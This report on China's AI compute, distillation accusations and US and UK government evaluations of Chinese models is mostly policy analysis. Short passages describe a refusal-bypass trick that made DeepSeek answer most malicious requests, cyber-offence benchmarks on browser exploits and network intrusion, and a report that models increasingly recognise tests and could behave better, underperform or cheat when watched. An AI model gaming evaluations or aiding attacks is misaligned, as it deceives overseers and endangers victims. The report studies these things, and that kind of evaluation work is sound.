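| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Filings by foreign chip companies |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | Indictments and press investigations |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports |
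| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Tenders and reports on data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

ChinaTalk also worked from the opposite direction in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which starts with the computing needed to train and run China's models, then allows for idle chips. It assumes that 20% of the fleet is working at any moment, within a range of 10% to 30%. The result was also about 2.8 million, and the two writers did not compare results until they had finished. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since assuming 10% would have roughly doubled the estimate. ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is correct within an order of magnitude, a much wider margin than the 90% range it gives.

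Counting the processor dies China makes would probably overstate its output of AI chips, a problem familiar from Soviet missile factories. China can probably make many more dies than it can turn into finished chips, because it is short of the high-bandwidth memory they need. ChinaTalk warns that even finished chips may not reach their advertised speed. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia.

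In a speech cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's estimate, a Chinese official said the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if 8-bit. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is about 1.8 million, so the claim doesn't look inflated, but nobody can test it properly without knowing which arithmetic and which chips it covers.

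### Estimating what smugglers hide

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of China's AI compute to estimate, because the people who know the numbers have broken the law and have reason to hide them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

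Epoch AI first listed cases in which chips allegedly went missing or were diverted from legal channels. These cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about 90%. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, although the indictment states only that $510 million worth reached China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

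A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation shows why the range is so wide. If half of those 282,000 reached China, and investigators have discovered a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 141,000 / 0.25 = 564,000. If they have discovered only 10%, the total is 1.4 million, and at 80% it is 176,000. Nobody knows the true rate. Epoch AI chose 25% as its central value partly because of studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

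It therefore made another estimate from sales in China, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, but a dealer's annual sales could range from about 200 to 12,000 chips. This gave a central figure of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 in the estimate based on missing chips. Some cases appear in both lists, so the two results are not fully independent.

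Such estimates can change quickly. ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public. In September 2026 Epoch AI found another clue in trade statistics, which it lists in its *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two customs services classify goods or record their origin.

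### Data centres from above

A large data centre is easier to find than a crate of chips. Cottier and Bye used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). They estimate that the campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers. This makes it one of China's largest AI sites, with about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

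Pictures of buildings, substations and cooling equipment help analysts estimate a site's power, and then its compute if they know which chips are inside. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. Two years earlier the figure was 1.9 kilowatts, because older chips did less computation with the same electricity. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, Horinger's 286 megawatts would support about 256,000 H100-equivalents. The real number must be lower because Huawei's chips are less efficient, and lower still if some halls are empty or do ordinary cloud computing.

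For the same reason, a country's electricity supply sets only a loose upper limit on its compute. China has abundant power but lacks efficient chips to use it.

### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI's latest estimates, based on customs records, are that about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has a larger share of the chips by number, about 18%, because many of its chips are slow.

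Published ratios still differ a lot. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang says the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, while Parrack (2026) uses nine times in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Much of the difference may come from which chips are counted as Chinese. Leading designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the time of ChinaTalk's estimate, and if 75% of that was in the United States, the American total was about 15 million. Epoch AI put Chinese companies' holdings at 1.16 million at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and foreign data centres, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. These figures give an American lead of about 13 to 1. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents reduces the lead to 8 to 1, and using ChinaTalk's total for China instead, which includes rented chips, reduces it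 to about 5 to 1.

These totals also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 70% of the H100-equivalents ChinaTalk thought China had from all sources a few months earlier.

### What compute counts miss

The CIA tried to estimate total Soviet computing power in 1986, but such a total is useful only if analysts know what the rival can do with it. That is hard to judge, partly because better algorithms can make a rival more capable without changing its chip count. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat models from larger training runs with a small fraction of their compute, and photographs could not have revealed the design that made this possible.

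Developers also use more and more compute after training, by having a model write out a long chain of reasoning or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Each token that V3 generates takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 100,000-token attempt uses 100 times as much compute as a 1,000-token answer and may succeed where the short one fails. The training run is the same size in both cases. Memory and communication between chips matter more at this stage, so the H100-equivalent undervalues chips like the H20. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a chip-comparison index that accounts for both.

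Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's estimate. Chinese companies can generally use advanced chips in foreign data centres legally, for example at a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer. It doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This argument is weak because, as one reader pointed out, chips in the same building can train a model together wherever the customer is. A better reason to discount rented compute is that another government could cut off China's access, possibly in a crisis, when a military would need it most.

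### Distillation and the House finding

In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records its answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but American developers forbid competitors to do it with theirs. If a Chinese company does it anyway, it gains some of the benefit of an American training run, and a count of Chinese chips would not include that benefit.

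In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The three American agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, often through resellers that disguised where the requests came from, and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

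The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China went further that November, when they reported on Chinese open-weight models. They investigated the models' origin, data and training, according to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply training data. But the chairmen drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, including the one from September, so their finding is only partly independent of the agencies' accusation.

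A year earlier, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the company's researchers had said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained some text written by other companies' AI. Their denial covers only R1 and does not address the 2026 accusations about later models.

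The accusation of distillation is credible, because American companies can see the traffic to their own models. The evidence about V3 is weaker. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after the original V3 and R1, so the list must either refer partly to later versions or contain mistakes. It also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which DeepSeek could have used in time for the original versions.

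Distillation's contribution is even harder to judge. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of V3's training data and, at an assumed $10 per million tokens, would cost $100,000. But a small set of excellent answers can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text. The main saving would come from not having to repeat the research behind the American model, and nobody has measured that saving.

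How much distillation contributed to these models matters a great deal for forecasting, but little for defending against them. If American companies manage to block distillation, progress should slow in a country that depends on it but not in one with strong research of its own. An assessor could check whether progress slows after a successful crackdown.

### Is compute still the best indicator?

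Parrack makes the strongest case for counting compute. As AI systems take over more AI research, a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and experiments at once, and deploy more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Compute would then be a better guide to national strength than it was when humans did most of the research. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. However, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's compute alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

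Sceptics can point out that Chinese models are much closer to American ones than a simple compute count would predict. In April 2026 the Taipei Times (2026) covered a report that the performance gap had effectively closed. Wang, writing in November, still gives American developers a lead of six to nine months. The compute of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). A seven-to-one lead in compute is 2.8 doublings, so if capability depended on compute alone, China would be about 25 months behind.

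Compute is a poor measure of a country's best model, as the sceptics say, but a much better measure of how much AI the country can use at once and how many large training runs it can carry out. Several proposals for AI agreements would limit compute for this reason. But a small share of the national total may be enough to train one dangerous model. V3 took 2,048 chips, less than 0.1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. A run 150 times as large, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need about 195,000 H100s for 90 days at V3's utilization, or 7% of the same estimate. The harder requirement is connecting that many good chips so that they can work on one model, and a satellite can find a site of that size.

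## Governments test rival models, 2025 and 2026

Governments can count a rival country's chips to estimate what it might be able to train, but once a company there releases an open-weight model, they can test the model directly. The CIA could not do this with the newest Soviet mainframes. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and since 2025 the US government has tested several of them against American ones.

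The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests rival models for the US government. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), joined it for one of the tests.

### Running a rival's model at home

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. Because they did not use Z.ai's service, the company could not refuse them access, see their questions or secretly substitute another model. They repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published, and the matching scores showed that the model was running properly. Unlike the software on an inspected drone, a downloaded model does not change after the test, although its developer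 may release a better one a month later.

Running a model takes more hardware than downloading it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips.

The US government can also compare the two countries' models more thoroughly than the Chinese government can, because it has better access. The leading American models are closed, so outsiders can only send questions to the developer's service, where filters block many dangerous requests. CAISI tested versions of several American models with those filters switched off, but a Chinese government tester would normally have to use the public versions.

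### The reports of 2025

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarised the first results that September. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. An American model of similar ability cost 35% less to use. When testers applied a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

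Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His claim was fair for hacking but too sweeping for other subjects, as the next report showed. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, also from Moonshot. The model scored 93% on a set of advanced high school mathematics problems, against 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and was three points behind GPT-5 on graduate-level science questions. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%, a gap that a government running only the mathematics test would have missed.

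### Nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of the model on 1 May. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were *held out*, meaning the questions were not public and DeepSeek could not have trained on them.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
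| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported faults) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (rewriting a tool in another language), held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, held out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
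| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

A simple average of the percentages would be a poor way to compare many models, because some tests are far harder than others and not every model took every test. CAISI instead used an approach based on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ, every task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success depends only on the difference:

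pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The method estimates all abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the results, here from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it does not penalise a model that took mostly hard tests.

The formula has a convenient property. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap between their abilities. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which 400 points means ten times the odds:

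ratio of odds = 10^(difference in score ÷ 400)

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times (10^1.15) those of V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

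None of the differences in the table looks 14-fold, mainly because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves 90% of the easy half of a test and 5% of the hard half, or 47.5% overall. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99% of the easy half and 43% of the hard half, or 71% overall. The odds calculated from those totals differ less than threefold.

A single ability score is still a simplification. V4 Pro equalled GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but solved less than half as many hacking challenges, so the figure of 14 is an average of very different gaps.

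### Eight months or two

CAISI estimated V4 Pro's capability lag by finding the American model with the most similar scores and comparing release dates, much as the CIA had compared delivery dates for Soviet computers. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own report compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

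Both figures can be worked out from CAISI's table. On six of the nine tests, V4 Pro either beat Opus 4.6 or came within five percentage points of it, which suggests a lag of about two months. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three, which DeepSeek had left out of its report. CAISI had committed to its full list of tests before seeing any results.

Part of the difference probably comes from practice on public questions. V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but 16 behind on PortBench, a held-out one. Practice cannot explain everything, though, because the hacking challenges are also public and V4 Pro did badly on them. It seems to have been weaker at some long tasks as well as better prepared for familiar ones.

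The margin of error reflects little of the uncertainty in the estimated lag. American models rose from roughly V4 Pro's level to GPT-5.5's in about eight and a half months, or 54 points a month, so an error of 28 points changes the lag by about two weeks. Choosing different tests changed it by six months.

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only similar American model in the same price range. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. In 2025, CAISI had found that a comparable American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's models.

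### GLM-5.2 moves the estimate

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Three weeks later, CAISI reported that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed those models by about six months overall and four months in hacking.

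CAISI matched V4 Pro with an American model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. The scores give less support than these dates do to the conclusion that China had gained two months on the United States since V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 clearly beat V4 Pro only on the hacking challenges, by 39% to 32%. On the seven other tests that both models took, their scores were within about two percentage points of each other.

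A change in the tests may explain some of this. The July evaluation had no abstract reasoning test, so it left out ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had trailed by the most. It also added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can break into a web browser. CAISI estimates made ten weeks apart may therefore differ by a month or two even if Chinese models have not gained or lost ground on American ones.

### Kimi K3 and the hacking tests

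Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The company said K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model (Gordon, 2026). The British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

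ExploitBench gives a model 41 real faults in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each fault, the model tries to build an *exploit*, a program that uses the fault to attack. Progress is measured by several milestones, from crashing the browser engine to *arbitrary code execution*, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never reached arbitrary code execution in 41 attempts, while the leading American models reached it in 20 of 41 on average. With partial progress counted, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

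K3 may still be capable of a full exploit despite scoring zero out of 41. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing on all 41. Even a 7% success rate would be far below the leaders' 49%.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, so the average step is the better comparison.

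The testers stated several limits:

- They ran only a selected set of tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone.
- The simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a route that its designers built for the attacker. Success shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems.
- The American models ran without their usual filters.

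Testing models with their filters off is the right way to compare what they can do, but it doesn't show which model is more dangerous in a criminal's hands. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. A stronger American model that refuses to help may be less useful to an attacker than a weaker model that complies.

### Rankings that showed no gap

Other measurements of K3 gave very different results. Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, ranked K3 first for building web pages. The Decoder gave its score as 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also tied with Sol in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that the commanding American lead was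 gone. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that within a week the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

These rankings measure which web pages people prefer, so they do not contradict the hacking tests. On the usual 400-point scale, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means that people preferred K3's pages about 57% of the time. That is a real advantage for a company that makes websites, but it is almost no evidence of skill at breaking into a browser or at difficult mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%.

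The Decoder suggests one reason for such an uneven profile. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers distilled from Claude, those answers would include little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block it. K3 could then match American models on ordinary tests but lack their hacking ability. The results are consistent with this, but they would look similar if Moonshot had put less effort into training K3 to hack.

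### How far to trust the tests

Outsiders cannot check PortBench. CAISI built the test, keeps its questions secret and had not published a full description of it when it reported on V4 Pro. A Chinese official could reasonably object that an American agency had measured an American lead with a test that only Americans can see. CAISI would answer that a public test soon stops measuring capability accurately because developers train on it. The best defence of the finding is that anyone with the hardware can rerun the public tests, including hacking challenges that also show a large gap. An allied government could check the private part of the evaluation. UK AISI's role in the K3 tests is a step towards that, although it works closely with CAISI and has a similar outlook.

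The choice of tests is harder to defend as neutral. For V4 Pro, CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight. The table has one abstract reasoning test and three mathematics tests, so ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as all the mathematics together. On the nine tests in the table, the three that V4 Pro did worst on would carry half the weight. Giving more weight to mathematics and science would shorten the measured lag, and there is no correct set of weights. Fixing the list in advance stops a tester from picking tests to get a wanted answer, but the original list can still favour one side. For a government worried about cyberattacks, the hacking score alone is more useful than any average.

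Scores also depend on *elicitation*, the effort a tester puts into getting the best out of a model. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and the amount of text a model may produce. CAISI also reported two different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, 21.4% on 8 July and 24% on 23 July.

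CAISI addressed this problem by giving every model the same limits and supporting software. In the hacking challenges, each model could use up to a million tokens, with output tokens counted in full and input tokens at a lower rate. This is fair in one sense, but the same tools may suit one model better than another. Bloggers complained of the opposite bias in K3's published results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that Moonshot ran its tests at maximum effort, which typically took many more tokens than Fable or Sol used in similar tests.

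A hostile user may get more from a model than CAISI did, which is the more serious concern for a defender. Users of an open-weight model can retrain it for hacking, remove its refusals and spend far more on each attack. CAISI did not test any model with its built-in refusals removed. Its scores are therefore closer to a lower limit than an upper limit on what a Chinese model can do.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. This mainly threatens tests of behaviour, since a model may behave better when it recognises the test. It could also distort a capability test if the model performed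 below its ability or found a way to cheat.

Finally, publishing quickly leaves less time for thorough testing. Remler's report for CNAS, which Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) translates into Chinese, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. CAISI took five weeks for Kimi K2 Thinking, three for GLM-5.2 and one for K3, and the K3 report covered only hacking. Three days might be enough to issue a warning, but would hardly be enough to estimate how far a model lags behind American ones.

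### Models that nobody has released

All these tests compare models that developers chose to make available. A country's strongest model may be one that a company is still testing, considers too dangerous to sell, or has built for the armed forces.

The existence of such models on the American side is no secret. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a comment on an online forum, gave an example from spring 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on one public index, which suggests a lag of less than two months. But Anthropic already had a much stronger model, Mythos, in February, and the writer thought this alone made the true gap about six months.

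The correction can go either way:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Suppose Chinese companies release their models six months after American companies release comparable ones. If American companies hold a model for three months before releasing it and Chinese companies hold theirs for one, the real lag is eight months. If a Chinese laboratory has instead secretly held its best model for five months, the real lag is four months.

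Chinese companies compete with each other for users and prestige, so they have had good reasons to release quickly. They are therefore less likely to hold back a commercial model for long. This competition is little evidence about a version that the PLA has trained on its own data, because a developer could give the military a special model and publish the ordinary one. CAISI's tests would then cover only the model that any buyer can get. Large hidden training runs would still need chips and power, so estimates of both can put some limit on how capable a hidden model could be. A smaller hidden improvement, such as retraining K3 for hacking, would leave almost no trace in those estimates.

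### The dispute over CAISI's independence

A government tester is useful to other countries only if they think it would publish an unwelcome result. In 2026, CAISI's critics began to doubt that it could. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of running CAISI in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

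In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that investigates competition with China, wrote to Lutnick asking for an explanation (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He cited press reports alleging that the White House had forced out both directors, that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and that it had been blocked from publishing assessments of models. Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda.

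The complaint about censorship is easy to confirm. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. That December it found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Its reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 don't include such figures.

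The other allegations are weaker evidence. Khanna belongs to the opposition and was relaying newspaper reports. The letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that, according to press reports, the White House ousted him.

The administration says publicly that CAISI is the companies' main government contact for testing and that its reports on Chinese models help keep America ahead. Lutnick presented the first DeepSeek report in those terms. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI is to publish findings on censorship "as appropriate", which allows officials to withhold them. Officials could argue that a report on how well a model attacks computers is sometimes better kept secret, but that argument hardly applies to a measure of propaganda. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) noted that officials gave no reason for Fall's departure.

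In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House group to coordinate the government's work on AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). This may bring model testing and secret intelligence closer together, which could improve the government's own judgement but leave outsiders with less public information.

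The published reports show little sign of slanted scores. In 2026 CAISI reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American equivalent, that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world, and that K3 could attack a weak network by itself. These findings don't fit Lutnick's description of a rival far behind. Blocking reports would still bias the published results as a whole, even if every report was accurate. If four Chinese models were three, five, seven and nine months behind and officials suppressed the report on the closest one, the published average lag would rise from six months to seven.

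### Why the lag estimates differ

| Estimate | Period or date | Lag | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Best Chinese model with past American leaders, every day |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months | V4 Pro with American models on CAISI's tests |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Best open-weight model with past leaders, every day |
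| CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months; 4 in hacking | GLM-5.2 with American models on revised tests |
| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | At least 4 months, best guess 6 | One writer's overall judgement of K3 |
| Remler | 2026 | 3–12 months | Range for Chinese models generally |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Upper limit for Chinese models, with chip controls and a crackdown on distillation |

The last row comes from Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The rows are more consistent than they look, because much of the variation comes from differences in definitions.

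Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depend on how the lag is defined. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In 2026 it counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if the leader was not clearly better, allowing for statistical error, which gave a lag of four months. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score gave six months. A third method converts index points into time. The open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI has found that the leading models gain about 14 points a year, which gives a lag of nearly seven months. All three figures are based on almost the same data. Epoch AI warns that they may be too low, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and American companies hold back some of their best models.

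The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. CAISI measures it when a Chinese model comes out, which is when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears. If K3 was six months behind in July and no Chinese company improved on it until November, the lag just before the new release would be ten months. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, so its figure of seven months for 2023 to 2025 includes the growth between releases. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

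Some estimates give the gap as a percentage difference in scores rather than in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University figure of 2.7% in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%. Such figures are hard to interpret because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. A model that scores 94% is three points behind one that scores 97%, but it makes twice as many mistakes.

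In the newest comparison, from 8 December 2026, the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). This 18-point gap can't be compared with January's four-point gap because the index changed in between, and questions that are not public now make up 60% of the weight. On the new version alone, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

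This widening is real, but it does not show that China is further behind in time. If American models kept gaining seven points about every five weeks, 18 points would be about three months of progress, or six months at half that pace. Settling the question would require running older American models on the new version of the index to find when one first scored 47.

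## How threat assessments separate AI ambition from AI capability, 2023 to 2026

Government threat assessments are supposed to cover both intentions and capabilities, and the published versions mix three kinds of statement that need different evidence: what a rival wants, what it can do now, and what it will probably be able to do later. Plans and budgets are good evidence of an aim, but only tests or actual use can show a present ability. For example, a benchmark can show that a Chinese model is six months behind an American one, but not what Beijing intends to do with it. A forecast needs evidence of both aims and present abilities, along with reasoning about possible obstacles.

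### China's aim for 2030

The U.S. Intelligence Community's March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment calls China the most capable competitor in AI and says in the same sentence that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030".

The first half of that sentence describes present ability and fits the tests of Chinese models, but it only ranks China and does not indicate how far behind the United States it is. The second half describes an aim, for which the best public evidence is China's 2017 plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, though the plan did not mention displacing the United States. The agencies did not define leadership. Their 2025 assessment used the phrase "most influential AI power", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). A country could become the most influential by giving away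 good models, without having the best one.

The 2030 date is China's goal, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the agencies' forecast. The agencies did not estimate how likely China was to succeed, and they used no probability terms or confidence levels in the passage on AI. The classified version may include them. The agencies also wrote that they were focusing on threats during the next year, so 2030 is well beyond the period they were mainly assessing.

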